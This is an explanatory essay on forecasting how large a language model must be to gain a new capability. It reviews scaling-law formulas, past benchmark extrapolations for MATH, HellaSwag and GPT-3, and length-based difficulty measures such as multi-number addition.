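# Measuring Task Difficulty to Forecast the Model Size a New Capability Needs

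## What does it mean to forecast model size from task difficulty?

Forecasting model size from task difficulty means estimating how large a neural network must be to do something that no existing network can do. A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and its size, N, is the number of parameters it has. The forecaster gives the task a difficulty score and converts it into a parameter count, using a rule fitted to easier tasks and smaller models. Size largely determines how much a model costs to train and run, so a credible estimate would help to show who could build such a system and when.

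Language models are networks that write text. They learn by predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. During training, the model takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. With natural logarithms, a loss of 2 means the model typically gave the correct token a probability of e^−2, or about one in seven.

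Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) estimated that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, with two to make the prediction and about four to work out the corrections. For a model with N parameters trained on D tokens of text, C ≈ 6ND.

### The loss formula

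Kaplan and colleagues trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that the loss fell along a smooth power law as models grew. With plenty of training text, each doubling of the number of parameters multiplied the loss by 0.95. They concluded that a developer with ten times the compute should use most of it to make the model about five times larger, and should less than double the amount of text.

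Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters and came to a different answer: model and text should grow in equal proportion. One of their three methods was to fit a formula, whose form Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, trace to earlier work by Rosenfeld and colleagues:

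L(N,D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the added loss from having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the added loss from having seen only D tokens. A, B, α and β are constants that the researcher fits to the results of many training runs.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested the advice by comparing two models with the same training compute. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens of text; Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and Gopher scored 60.0%. Porian and colleagues later traced the disagreement with the 2020 result to choices of method that matter most in small models, such as which parameters to count and how carefully to tune each model size.

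The formula's constants also had to be corrected. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) refitted the formula to 240 data points recovered from a published figure. The original constants implied that the best ratio was about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla had used 20. The fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding in the published paper made the fit worse. The new constants are E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366, and they imply a best ratio of about 20.

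With these constants, the formula gives Gopher a loss of 1.82 + 0.05 + 0.13 = 2.00 and Chinchilla a loss of 1.82 + 0.08 + 0.08 = 1.97 (the terms are rounded). A model with 20 billion parameters would also reach Gopher's loss if trained on about 3 trillion tokens, and one with 10 billion would need about 40 trillion. Below roughly 7 billion parameters, no amount of text would be enough. So even for a target as well defined as a loss of 2.00, the model size needed depends on the amount of training text.

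### Why a predicted loss is not a predicted ability

The formula gives an average error over all kinds of text. Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, point out that someone must still interpret that average to relate it to performance. Suppose that one token in a million belongs to the answers of some task, and that a larger model raises the probability of those tokens from e^−10 to 1. The larger model has mastered the task, but its average loss has fallen by only 0.00001, far less than the standard error of 0.03 on E alone in the refitted formula.

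Loss is some guide to ability. Lourie, Cho and colleagues rely on a finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models with the same loss have the same abilities when the training data stay fixed. But this finding does not show which ability arrives at which loss. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably with loss on only 18. On the rest, it jumped, fell, fluctuated or showed no trend. The usual method assumes that average loss is enough to predict performance on every task, as *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) notes, and for most of these tasks that assumption looks wrong.

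Researchers forecast more accurately when they measure something about the task itself. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) describes a method that uses compute to predict the loss on each task's correct answers, then uses that loss to predict accuracy. For a model left out of the fitting, the predicted combined score was 0.3837 and the actual score was 0.3865. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), a measure tailored to each task had a typical forecasting error of 0.024, compared with 0.059 for general loss and 0.055 for compute.

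Both methods, though, fit curves to the accuracies of existing models. Forecasts from such benchmark curves have a mixed record, and when every model fails completely, there is no curve to extend. A difficulty score is meant to make a forecast possible in that case.

### The two steps

Every forecast of this kind needs a number, d, for the task's difficulty and a rule for converting d into the required model size, N*. N* is the smallest parameter count at which a model reaches a stated success rate when trained and used under stated conditions.

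Barnett and Besiroglu's method has both steps. Their difficulty number is "k-performance", the average number of samples a judge must see to reliably tell the model from a human expert. If a grandmaster needs 250 moves to tell a chess program from another grandmaster, the program has a k-performance of 250. Most games end in fewer moves, so such a program should play about as well as a grandmaster.

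The second step uses the loss formula. Each token gives an ideal judge, on average, L − E units of evidence. A judge who stops at 90% confidence needs about 1.76 units, so k ≈ 1.76/(L − E) tokens. Human judges need more tokens, by a factor that Barnett and Besiroglu call the slowdown. For a target of 1,000 tokens and a slowdown of 10, L − E must shrink to 0.0176, about a ninth of Chinchilla's value. With the refitted constants, and the split between parameters and training text that uses the least compute, that takes about 39 trillion parameters. The method produces a complete forecast, which few proposals do, but it gives an upper bound at best, since a system can be competent without resembling a person, and Barnett and Besiroglu call their own estimates highly speculative.

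### Four meanings of "needed"

Forecasters use "needed size" for four different quantities, and a simple task shows how much they can differ. Dimitris Papailiopoulos keeps a public leaderboard for the smallest transformer (the network design behind most language models) that can add two ten-digit numbers with at least 99% accuracy on 10,000 test sums.

The **representable size** is the smallest model size at which some setting of the parameters does the task, however that setting is found. On the leaderboard as of April 2026, one contributor had done the task with 10 parameters set by hand. This proves that 10 parameters are enough, but not that 10 is the minimum.

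The **trainable size** is the smallest number of parameters at which training finds values that work. The leaderboard's record was 62 parameters, and *MicroAdder* (Zarechnev, 2026) reports a model with 57, trained from random values. Zarechnev compared this with hand-coded models of about 40 parameters and concluded that having to discover the solution takes 1.43 times as many parameters. The ratio is 5.7 if the comparison is with the ten-parameter entry.

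The **most compute-efficient size** is the one that makes the best use of a given amount of compute. The leaderboard does not track it, but Zarechnev's notes allow a rough estimate. At 75 parameters, only about one random start in ten learned to add, so a success took ten runs on average. By the 6ND rule, one run of a 750-parameter network on the same number of tokens uses as much compute as those ten. Any network below 750 parameters that learned reliably in a run of that length would therefore have needed less compute per success. Zarechnev then changed the practice sums so that long chains of carrying came up more often, and all three starts at 74 parameters succeeded. This removed most of the reason to use a larger network, even though the task had not changed.

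Finally, the **observed size** is the size of the models that succeed today. The challenge began with two models built by AI coding agents, which had 6,080 and 1,644 parameters. An estimate of the needed size based on the smaller model would have been 29 times Zarechnev's figure and 164 times the hand-coded one.

Large models show the same spread. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that the best size for Gopher's training budget was 67 billion parameters, but Gopher had 280 billion. Models can also be smaller than the best size for their training budget. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that 20 tokens per parameter is the best ratio only for training loss at a fixed training budget. Developers often train a smaller model for much longer because it is cheaper to run.

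None of the four sizes means much without a stated network design and a rule for counting parameters. Liu, in *181-parameter transformer-like models for 10-digit addition*, expects that a recurrent network, which passes a memory from one digit to the next, could probably add with fewer than ten parameters. Papailiopoulos counts a parameter once no matter how often the network reuses it, and leaves out fixed position codes. A forecast of when a capability will arrive concerns the cheapest or the observed size, whereas a mathematical proof about networks usually concerns the representable size. Confusing one size with another can make a forecast wrong by a factor of a hundred, even if the task's difficulty was measured correctly.

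### What a unit of difficulty must do

A forecaster must be able to measure a task's difficulty before any model succeeds at it. The most obvious measure, the failure rate of current models, cannot be used because when every model scores zero, it doesn't distinguish a task just out of reach from one far out of reach.

The difficulty scale also needs equal steps, because the conversion to parameters assumes that going from 3 to 4 multiplies the required model size by the same factor as going from 8 to 9. A ranking of tasks from easy to hard therefore does not help much. If the steps get larger towards the hard end, the forecast will be too low for the hardest tasks, where nobody can check it.

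The same tasks must be hard for different families of models, or a task has no single difficulty d. This assumption may not hold. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared two sets of models on the same tests, and on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions, one set's scores improved steadily while the other's rose and fell. The two research groups that tested the models had used different numbers of answer choices, among other details, so some of a task's apparent difficulty may come from how it is tested.

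The unit must also allow comparisons between different kinds of task. The number of digits works for comparing one addition with another, but not for comparing addition with chess. K-performance has the same problem. It gives 250 chess moves and 250 tokens of prose the same k, but I see no reason in the definition to think they are equally hard to produce.

### The arithmetic, and how errors grow

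If a scale did meet these demands, the simplest rule from difficulty to size would be a straight line in the logarithm of N:

log10 N* = c + d/s

Here s is the difficulty gained per tenfold increase in size, and 10^c is the number of parameters needed at difficulty 0. Two known points are enough to calculate both s and c. Suppose that models with 1 billion parameters can just manage tasks of difficulty 4, and models with 10 billion can just manage difficulty 6. Then s = 2 and c = 9 − 4/2 = 7. A task of difficulty 9 would then need 10^(7 + 4.5), or about 320 billion, parameters.

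An error of one unit in d multiplies or divides N* by 10^(1/s). With s = 2, that is a factor of about 3.2, so a forecaster who is unsure whether the task's difficulty is 8 or 10 gets a range from 100 billion to 1 trillion parameters. With s = 0.5, an error of one unit would multiply or divide N* by 100.

Barnett and Besiroglu's method has this form. If d is the logarithm of k, then s equals α, or 0.348, and each unit of d multiplies the needed size by about 750. Their 15th-to-85th percentile range for the slowdown alone is about 10 to 289, which spans 1.5 units of difficulty and therefore a factor of more than 10,000 in parameters.

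An error in s makes the forecast less accurate the further it extrapolates. In the example above, suppose the true s beyond the 10-billion-parameter model is 1.5 instead of 2. A task at difficulty 9, three units past that model, then needs 1 trillion parameters, about three times the forecast of 320 billion. A task at difficulty 12 needs 100 trillion, ten times the forecast of 10 trillion.

Loss curves, which are far more regular than task scores, already have this problem. Lourie, Cho and colleagues fitted the loss formula to several separate samples of training runs on models of 4 to 34 million parameters. The fits agreed near the data but diverged farther from it, because each sample gave a different value for E. A difficulty forecast has uncertainty in d as well as in the line. The value of c also needs a date, because better training methods reduce the model size a given task needs.

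## What happened when benchmark scores were extended to larger models?

The simplest way to forecast the model size a task needs is to plot several models' scores on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions, against the logarithm of model size or training compute. The forecaster then extends the line until it reaches the target score. This method uses no separate difficulty scale, and a task counts as hard if its line starts low and rises slowly. Researchers made three such forecasts between 2019 and 2021, which can now be checked against later models.

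### The MATH forecast

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, collected 12,500 problems from high-school mathematics competitions and counted a model's answer only if it was exactly right. Their best model scored 6.9%. A computer science PhD student who did not especially like mathematics scored about 40%. The researchers calculated that a model would need about 10^35 parameters to reach 40% if accuracy kept rising linearly with the logarithm of model size.

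The paper's table of results is enough to reconstruct the figure, though the calculation here is not the paper's own. GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, scored 5.4% with 0.1 billion parameters and 6.9% with 1.5 billion. That fifteenfold increase in size added 1.5 points, or 1.28 points for each tenfold increase. At that rate, the remaining 33.1 points to 40% would take 26 more tenfold increases, and 1.5 billion times 10^26 is about 10^35 parameters.

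The same two scores give a very different answer when extrapolated in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). GPT-2's odds rose from 0.057 to 0.074, or 25% for each tenfold increase in size. A score of 40% means odds of 0.67, nine times 0.074. At that rate, multiplying the odds by nine takes about ten tenfold increases in size, to about 10^19 parameters. The paper doesn't give this figure either.

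Changing only the scale divided the answer by 10^16, and we can't tell from GPT-2's scores which scale is right. Between 0.1 and 1.5 billion parameters, the two lines never differ by more than 0.05 percentage points, while the sampling error on each score, from a test of 5,000 questions, is over 0.3 points. A straight line in percentage points must eventually fail because it passes 100%, but the log-odds line could also be wrong.

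Sampling error also makes the slope uncertain. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the gain of 1.5 points has a standard error of about half a point. A gain of 2 points would put the needed size near 10^29 parameters, and a gain of 1 point near 10^48.

In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) made Minerva by further training PaLM, a family of Google language models, on technical text. The middle-sized Minerva, with 62.5 billion parameters, scored 43.4% on MATH when it attempted each problem 256 times and the researchers took its most common answer. The forecast in percentage points had overestimated the number of parameters needed by a factor of about 10^24, and the one in log-odds by about 10^8.

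The largest PaLM, without the extra training, had done roughly what the GPT-2 line implied. It had 540 billion parameters and scored 8.8%, where the line gives 10.2%. The smaller PaLM models fell well below the line, so PaLM's own trend was steeper. But a forecaster who had waited for PaLM's scores would still have asked for far too large a model:

| Scores extended to 40% | Size needed, straight line in percentage points | Size needed, straight line in log-odds |
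|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 0.1 and 1.5 billion parameters | 10^35 | 10^19 |
| PaLM, 8 and 540 billion parameters | 3 × 10^19 | 4 × 10^13 |

The forecasts failed mainly because developers changed things other than size. Lewkowycz and colleagues assembled 38.5 billion tokens of mathematical web pages and research papers, with the formulas kept intact. Further training on this text raised the 62-billion-parameter PaLM model's score from 4.4% to 27.6%. Making the model almost nine times larger without this training raised its score only to 8.8%.

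Voting over 256 attempts then raised the score from 27.6% to 43.4%, but it used as much compute per problem as one answer of the same length from a model with 16 trillion parameters. The model size needed to reach a given score therefore depends on how many attempts the user allows.

Minerva also wrote out its working before each answer, a practice called chain of thought. Hendrycks and colleagues had tried this in 2021 and found that it lowered accuracy. A trend line fitted to the 2021 scores could hardly have accounted for a technique that lowered them. Developers have since made the working much longer. Minerva could write at most 512 tokens per answer, whereas *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes about 395,000 mathematical training examples for a reasoning model, averaging about 6,100 tokens each. Training methods in general have also become more efficient.

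Hendrycks and colleagues offered 10^35 parameters as what would be needed if the existing trend continued, and concluded that progress on MATH would need new algorithms. New methods did arrive, so it would be unfair to treat the figure as a plain prediction that failed. But their own results already showed that the figure depended on the methods of 2021 at least as much as on the difficulty of the problems, since extra training on mathematics exercises had let a model with 0.1 billion parameters match one 130 times larger.

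### The HellaSwag forecast

Two years earlier, *HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) had made a similar forecast in computing time. Each HellaSwag question describes an everyday situation and offers four possible endings. People chose the right ending 95.6% of the time, while BERT-Large, the best model tested, scored 47.3%. Guessing would give 25%. Zellers and colleagues plotted accuracy against the logarithm of the time each model would take to train on a single graphics card (GPU). By extending the trend, they estimated that reaching human accuracy would take 10^9 GPU-hours, or over 100,000 years, "unless algorithmic improvements are made".

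That estimate has proved far more accurate than the one for MATH. If one card performs 10^13 useful operations a second, which is a round assumption, 10^9 hours comes to 3.6 × 10^25 operations. At 20 tokens per parameter, the rule C = 6ND becomes C = 120N², so that much compute would train a model of about 550 billion parameters. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, which came close to the ceiling on HellaSwag in 2023. The conversion from hours to operations could easily be off by a factor of several, and GPT-4's result does not show how much less compute would have been enough. Even so, the extrapolation gave roughly the right amount of compute four years ahead.

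One likely reason is that this line was extended less far relative to the range of observed scores. The models that Zellers and colleagues tested scored from about 31% to 47%, and the remaining 48 points were three times that range. On MATH, the remaining distance was 22 times the gain that Hendrycks and colleagues had observed.

HellaSwag has a different weakness as a measure of difficulty because it was built to be hard for particular models. A language model generated many false endings, and the ones that fooled BERT-Large were kept. When the smaller BERT-Base was used as the filter instead, BERT-Large scored 63% on the questions taken from how-to articles, compared with 45% on the how-to questions in the final test. People find such questions easy whichever filter is used. A forecaster would have drawn a different line for each version, although both tested the same skill.

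### The GPT-3 extrapolation

*Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (Finnveden, 2020) used the scores of eight models that OpenAI had trained for its GPT-3 paper, the largest of which had 175 billion parameters. Finnveden avoided plotting the scores directly against size because OpenAI had trained all eight models on 300 billion tokens, far more text than was efficient for the small ones. This made the small models unusually good for their size, so a line through the scores would have understated the benefit of making models larger.

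He therefore used models' loss to predict their benchmark scores. He sorted the benchmarks into 11 categories and rescaled each score so that 0 meant guessing and 1 meant the best possible result. Then he plotted the scores against the logarithm of each model's loss and extended the trends, once with straight lines and once with S-curves. He used the scaling laws of Kaplan and colleagues to estimate the resources needed to reach a given loss.

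Near-perfect scores appeared to require at least three orders of magnitude more compute, and Finnveden thought it more likely than not that they would arrive after five or six. In the scaling laws he used, compute grows as model size to the power 1.74, so five to six orders of magnitude more compute means a model 750 to 2,800 times the size of GPT-3, or about 130 to 490 trillion parameters.

Finnveden reported the first check, using PaLM, in *PaLM in “Extrapolating GPT-N performance”* (2022). Google had not published PaLM's loss, so he estimated it from the model's size and training text. PaLM's average score was right on the trend. The model scored above the trend on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, and below it on factual questions, completing passages and working out what a pronoun refers to. Finnveden did not rely much on the average because he had weighted the categories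 arbitrarily. He also pointed out that PaLM benefited from two more years of research, so a score on the trend could be slightly disappointing. A year later, GPT-4's average score on four of the benchmarks was also on the trend, with one score above it and two below.

PaLM used about eight times as much training compute as GPT-3, so its results tested only about one order of magnitude of a forecast that covered five or six. The conversion from loss to model size proved less reliable, because it used the scaling laws of Kaplan and colleagues, which Hoffmann and colleagues had just corrected. Finnveden accepted that high scores should therefore come sooner than he had projected, but he could not at first say how much sooner, because the two groups had measured loss on different text, divided into different tokens.

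The forecast of average scores did fairly well, partly because the errors in single categories cancelled out. Errors don't cancel this way in a forecast of when a model will be able to do one particular thing.

### Does a task's past gain predict its next gain?

If some tasks are inherently easy for neural networks and others are hard, then a task score that rises quickly between a small model and a medium one should also rise quickly between the medium model and a large one. The 2022 essay *Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?* reports a test of this idea on published results for Gopher, Chinchilla and PaLM.

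The correlation between a task's earlier and later gains was close to zero in almost every comparison. On BIG-bench, a large collection of varied tests, Gopher's gain on a task up to 7 billion parameters did not predict its gain from 7 to 280 billion. The same was true for the subjects in MMLU and for the step from Gopher to Chinchilla. For PaLM, the gain from 8 to 62 billion parameters explained only 4% of the variation in the gain from 62 to 540 billion. Converting Gopher's scores to log-odds did not improve the predictions.

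Several readers of the essay objected that noise could be hiding a real pattern. Many MMLU subjects have only about 100 questions, so a model that knows half the answers will often score 5 points too high or too low. The author replied that noise should make the correlation between the two gains negative, because if the medium model is lucky on a task, the first gain looks too large and the second too small.

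A little algebra helps here. Suppose each task improves by the same true amount at both steps, that these amounts have variance τ² across tasks, and that each score has independent noise with variance σ². The correlation between the two gains is then

(τ² − σ²) / (τ² + 2σ²)

The correlation is −0.5 with pure noise and zero when τ² equals σ². So a correlation of zero is compatible with real differences between tasks, provided they are about as large as the noise. One reader made the same point. The author replied that the differences and the noise were unlikely to cancel exactly in one data set after another, and I find that hard to dismiss.

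A stronger objection is that the test compares only three models. Its 60 tasks are not 60 independent observations of how models scale, because the same models answered all of them and anything peculiar to their training could affect every result. The smallest models were also close to guessing, so differences between their scores meant little. Critics wanted curves through many models over several orders of magnitude, and one of them thought that PaLM's gains did correlate when measured in log-odds. The test still shows that the most recent gain on a single task, which is often most of what forecasters have, is a poor guide to the next one, though it does not show that progress is unpredictable in principle.

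### Sudden jumps and the choice of metric

On some tasks, scores stay near chance as models grow and then climb steeply, a pattern researchers call emergence. Finnveden saw it in GPT-3's scores for arithmetic and unscrambling letters, which did not improve among the smaller models and then rose very fast. He left both categories out of his straight-line forecasts. Emergent scores are the hardest to extend, because the flat part of the curve doesn't show where the climb will begin.

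The usual reply, which Schaeffer and others made in 2023, is that the metric creates the jump. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, and the errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^10:

| Chance of getting one token right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
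| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |

Scores based only on whole answers barely change until p reaches about 70%, then rise rapidly, even though p itself improves steadily throughout.

*Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways of scoring the same multiple-choice questions. If a model has to name the letter of the right option, the ability does not appear until the model has several billion parameters. If researchers instead compare the probabilities the model gives to the text of each option, scores track progress across a wide range of sizes.

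The reply does not cover every case. Lourie and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that some jumps survive a change of metric, and in 2026 they again concluded that a well-chosen metric removes only some of the irregularity. People also usually want the whole answer, and one wrong digit makes a calculation wrong. A smooth metric therefore helps a forecaster only if it can be reliably converted into the rate of correct whole answers. The p^10 rule for doing this assumes that errors are independent, which they may not be.

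### Going through the loss on the task

The most successful forecasts of benchmark scores take two steps. Bhagia and colleagues used this approach to predict the scores of two models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, from 16 smaller models with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Training the small models took less than 1% of the compute used for the two large ones.

In the first step, they fitted the loss formula of Hoffmann and colleagues to a loss, L, measured only on the text of each task's correct answers. The second step turns this loss into accuracy with an S-curve:

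Acc(L) = b + a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L0)))

As models get stronger, their loss falls and their accuracy rises from chance to nearly 100%. Bhagia and colleagues fitted a, b, k and L0 separately for each task, using about 1,400 snapshots of the small models taken during training. They also added an artificial point with zero loss and 100% accuracy, because on some tasks the small models never did well enough to show the shape of the curve at lower losses.

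On four of eight tasks, including MMLU and HellaSwag, the forecasts for both large models were within 2 points of the true scores. The average error over all eight tasks was about 4 points. When Bhagia and colleagues predicted accuracy in a single step from parameter count (N) and training tokens (D), the average error was more than 30 points. So most of the benefit came from measuring a quantity that was already improving smoothly in the small models.

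The method did worst on ARC, a set of school science questions. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the forecast for the harder half was off by 17.5% of the true score. Forecast errors were partly predictable. The more a small model's loss on a task varied from one snapshot to the next, the worse the forecast for the 7-billion-parameter model tended to be, with a correlation of 0.82. Bhagia and colleagues left two other tasks out of the main comparison because the scores were too noisy.

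Forecasting the size a model needs means running the method backwards, from a target score to a loss and from the loss to N. Small errors matter more in this direction. In an invented example, guessing gives 25% and the S-curve has a = 0.75, k = −10 and L0 = 0.6, so a score of 80% requires a loss of 0.50. Training text is plentiful, α is 0.3, and a model with 1 billion parameters has a loss of 0.7. If E is 0.40, the needed size is about 40 billion parameters, but raising E to 0.45 increases it to about 230 billion.

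At 40 billion parameters, though, the two versions differ by only 5 points of accuracy (80% and 75%). Bhagia and colleagues' forecasts have an average error close to that, and here a 5-point error changes the needed model size almost sixfold. The effect is larger on flatter curves. On the GPT-2 line for MATH, an error of one point multiplies or divides the needed size by six.

### How often the fits fail

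Bhagia and colleagues' results seem to conflict with Lourie and colleagues' (2025) finding that only 18 of 46 tasks improved smoothly and predictably with loss, but differences between the studies probably explain the gap. Lourie and colleagues compared task scores with loss on general text, while Bhagia and colleagues used the loss on each task's own answers. Bhagia and colleagues also gave their small and large models the same design and mixture of training text, and avoided the noisiest tasks. Their largest target model was only ten times the size of their largest small model.

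Another problem with general loss is that someone must choose the text to measure it on, and that choice can change how the same models compare on the same task. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama. With loss measured on C4, both groups of models followed the same line on HellaSwag. With loss measured on computer code, the models trained on C4 appeared to be much better. On CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, switching from C4 to code reversed which collection looked better.

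Some apparent failures occur because the models tested cover too narrow a range of losses to show a trend. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one group's models covered only a narrow range, and their scores showed no trend. Another group tested a wider range, and the trend was clearer. Lourie and colleagues describe their finding as one about current practice and accept that better techniques may make such forecasts more reliable. For now, a forecaster has to check that a trend exists for the specific task and models before extending it.

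### Counting successes over many attempts

In all 46 of those tasks, the model picks or ranks given answers. Writing a solution from scratch is closer to what most forecasters care about, and scores of zero are most common there. One remedy is to let the model try each problem many times and measure the pass rate at k attempts, which is the share of problems it solves at least once in k tries. A model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving each problem on any given attempt scores 0.1% with one attempt and 63% with a thousand. If that chance triples, the single-attempt score rises only to 0.3%, while the thousand-attempt score rises to 95%.

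Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, applied this idea to MATH and to GSM8K, a set of school word problems. They used Pythia, a family of eight models with between 14 million and 12 billion parameters, and fitted the formula

−log(pass rate at k) = E0 + C0 / C^α

where C is training compute and the constants E0, C0 and α depend on k. On GSM8K, E0 fell to about zero by 100 attempts, so the formula no longer implied a ceiling on the pass rate. Between one attempt and 10,000, α rose from 0.12 to 0.38, which means that extra training compute paid off faster.

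They then held out the results of the model trained with the most compute and tried to predict them from models trained with less. With 1 or 100 attempts per problem, the forecasts on GSM8K were reliable only when the fit included models within about two orders of magnitude of the target's compute. With 10,000 attempts, the limit was about one and a half orders of magnitude. Allowing many attempts reveals weak abilities, but it did not extend the range of reliable forecasts. If model size and training text grow in equal proportion, two orders of magnitude of compute correspond to one order of magnitude of model size. The 2021 MATH forecast had extrapolated 26 orders of magnitude in size beyond its largest GPT-2 model.

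Schaeffer and colleagues found a more stable relation when they predicted the pass rate from the probability that a model gives to a reference solution, instead of from compute. The constants in this relation barely changed even when fitted to models with 100,000 times less compute than the target model. The forecasts were about as accurate as those based on compute. But to forecast the pass rate of a model that does not exist yet, a forecaster must first predict the probability it would give to the solution.

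## Can difficulty be counted in digits, steps or skills?

A forecaster can measure difficulty by counting features of the problem itself, such as the numbers in a sum or the moves in a puzzle, even if every model scores zero or none has tried the problem. There is also a simple theory of how success should fall as the count rises.

It extends the p^10 rule for ten-token answers to any length. If a model gets each of n steps wrong with probability q, independently of the others, and one mistake ruins the answer, the chance of a correct answer is

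(1 − q)^n = e^(−n/ν), with ν = −1/ln(1 − q) ≈ 1/q

ν (nu) is the problem length at which the success rate falls to 1/e, or 37%. A model that errs once in a hundred steps has a ν of about 100. It solves 90% of ten-step problems, 37% of hundred-step problems and 0.7% of 500-step problems. The longest problem it can solve at a success rate r has ν × ln(1/r) steps, which is about a tenth of ν when r is 90%.

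The theory puts difficulty (n) and ability (ν) in the same unit, so a forecaster only has to learn how ν grows with model size. But it assumes that errors are independent. A model might never err on half of its problems, because it has found a sound method, and err on 2% of steps in the other half. From its average error rate of 1%, the formula predicts that it will solve 0.7% of 500-step problems, but it would solve about half. A model that detects and corrects its mistakes will also do better than the formula predicts. So forecasters need to check the exponential curve for each kind of task, including when they replace n with human working time.

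### Sums, brackets and lists

In *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026) checked the curve on models that write out a chain of thought before answering. They used five DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, with 1.5, 7, 14, 32 and 70 billion parameters. DeepSeek made these distilled models by training smaller existing networks to imitate the 671-billion-parameter R1.

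The models faced four tasks:

- add n whole numbers between 0 and 100 (addition)
- decide whether n brackets of three types are properly nested (brackets)
- decide whether a string of n binary digits has an even or odd number of ones (parity)
- name the number at a given position in a list of n numbers (index)

Laber and colleagues chose twelve lengths from 2 to 500 and generated 100 random problems of each length for each task. They counted an answer as wrong if the model had not finished its reasoning after 75,000 tokens. They then fitted the success rate with

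p(n) = p∞ + (p0 − p∞) e^(−n/ν)

where p0 is the success rate at a hypothetical length of zero and p∞ is the floor that success approaches on very long problems. The floor matters because a model that guesses "even" or "odd" will be right half the time. A second formula, fitted together with the first, makes ν grow as a power of model size, N^β.

On addition, the exponential curve fit the results well. The scale ν rose from 26.4 numbers for the smallest model to 363.5 for the largest. β was 0.69 (95% interval 0.53 to 0.85), so doubling the number of parameters multiplied ν by about 1.6. Changing the randomness of the models' answers barely affected β.

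The results for the other tasks were less tidy. Laber and colleagues fitted each task twice, once with the same floor for all five models and once with a separate floor for each. The shared floor predicted held-out results better on addition and index, and separate floors did better on brackets and parity. The table uses the better fit for each task, and its last column is calculated from the exponent.

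| Task | ν at 1.5 billion parameters | ν at 70 billion | Exponent β (95% interval) | Increase in size that doubles ν |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 26 | 363 | 0.69 (0.53 to 0.85) | 2.7 times |
| Index | 75 | 679 | 0.52 (0.19 to 0.86) | 3.8 times |
| Parity | 25 | 103 | 0.25 (−0.07 to 0.57) | 16 times |
| Brackets | 27 | 34 | 0.07 (−0.17 to 0.30) | 20,000 times |

The brackets result depends heavily on the choice of curve. With a floor shared by all models, the exponent is 0.69, the same as for addition. But on long strings the larger models levelled off near 50%, the rate for guessing, while the smaller ones levelled off near zero because they often gave no answer. When each model has its own floor, little of the improvement remains. Much of the apparent gain in bracket matching seems to have come from larger models being more likely to finish with a guess.

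On every task, correct answers also grew less than proportionally with the length of the problem. In the index task, doubling the list made them only 43% to 48% longer. Laber and colleagues suggest that a model can add several numbers at once without writing down each subtotal. If so, n is the number of items in the problem rather than the number of steps the model takes, and the independent-step theory fits the addition results without quite describing how the model adds. Larger models did not write systematically shorter solutions.

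### What would 500 numbers take?

The addition results are enough to forecast a model size. Suppose a model of this family must add 500 numbers correctly 90% of the time. If success starts at 100% for length zero and falls towards 0%, then e^(−500/ν) must equal 0.9, so ν must be about 4,750, which is 13 times its value for the 70-billion-parameter model. Since ν grows as N^0.69, the model must be 13^(1/0.69), or about 41, times as large, with 2.9 trillion parameters. The two ends of the interval for β give 1.4 and 8.9 trillion.

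The required success rate matters even more than the uncertainty in β:

| Success rate on 500 numbers | ν required | Parameters needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 720 | 190 billion |
| 90% | 4,750 | 2.9 trillion |
| 99% | 49,750 | 87 trillion |

None of these figures comes from Laber and colleagues, and all of them rest on simplifications. They assume a perfect score at length zero, which is generous. If the true value were 95%, reaching the 90% target would take 7.6 trillion parameters, and if it were below 90%, no model would be large enough. Setting the floor to zero is a safer assumption, because a model is very unlikely to guess the sum of 500 numbers. The forecast also starts from the 70-billion-parameter model's own ν, which makes little difference because that model lies almost exactly on the fitted trend.

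The choice between the two versions of the fit makes more difference. With separate floors, the addition exponent is 0.58 and ν at 70 billion parameters is 250, so the same arithmetic gives about 11 trillion parameters. That is further from the shared-floor estimate of 2.9 trillion than either end of that estimate's interval. The 2.9 trillion figure is the better estimate because the shared floor predicted held-out results better.

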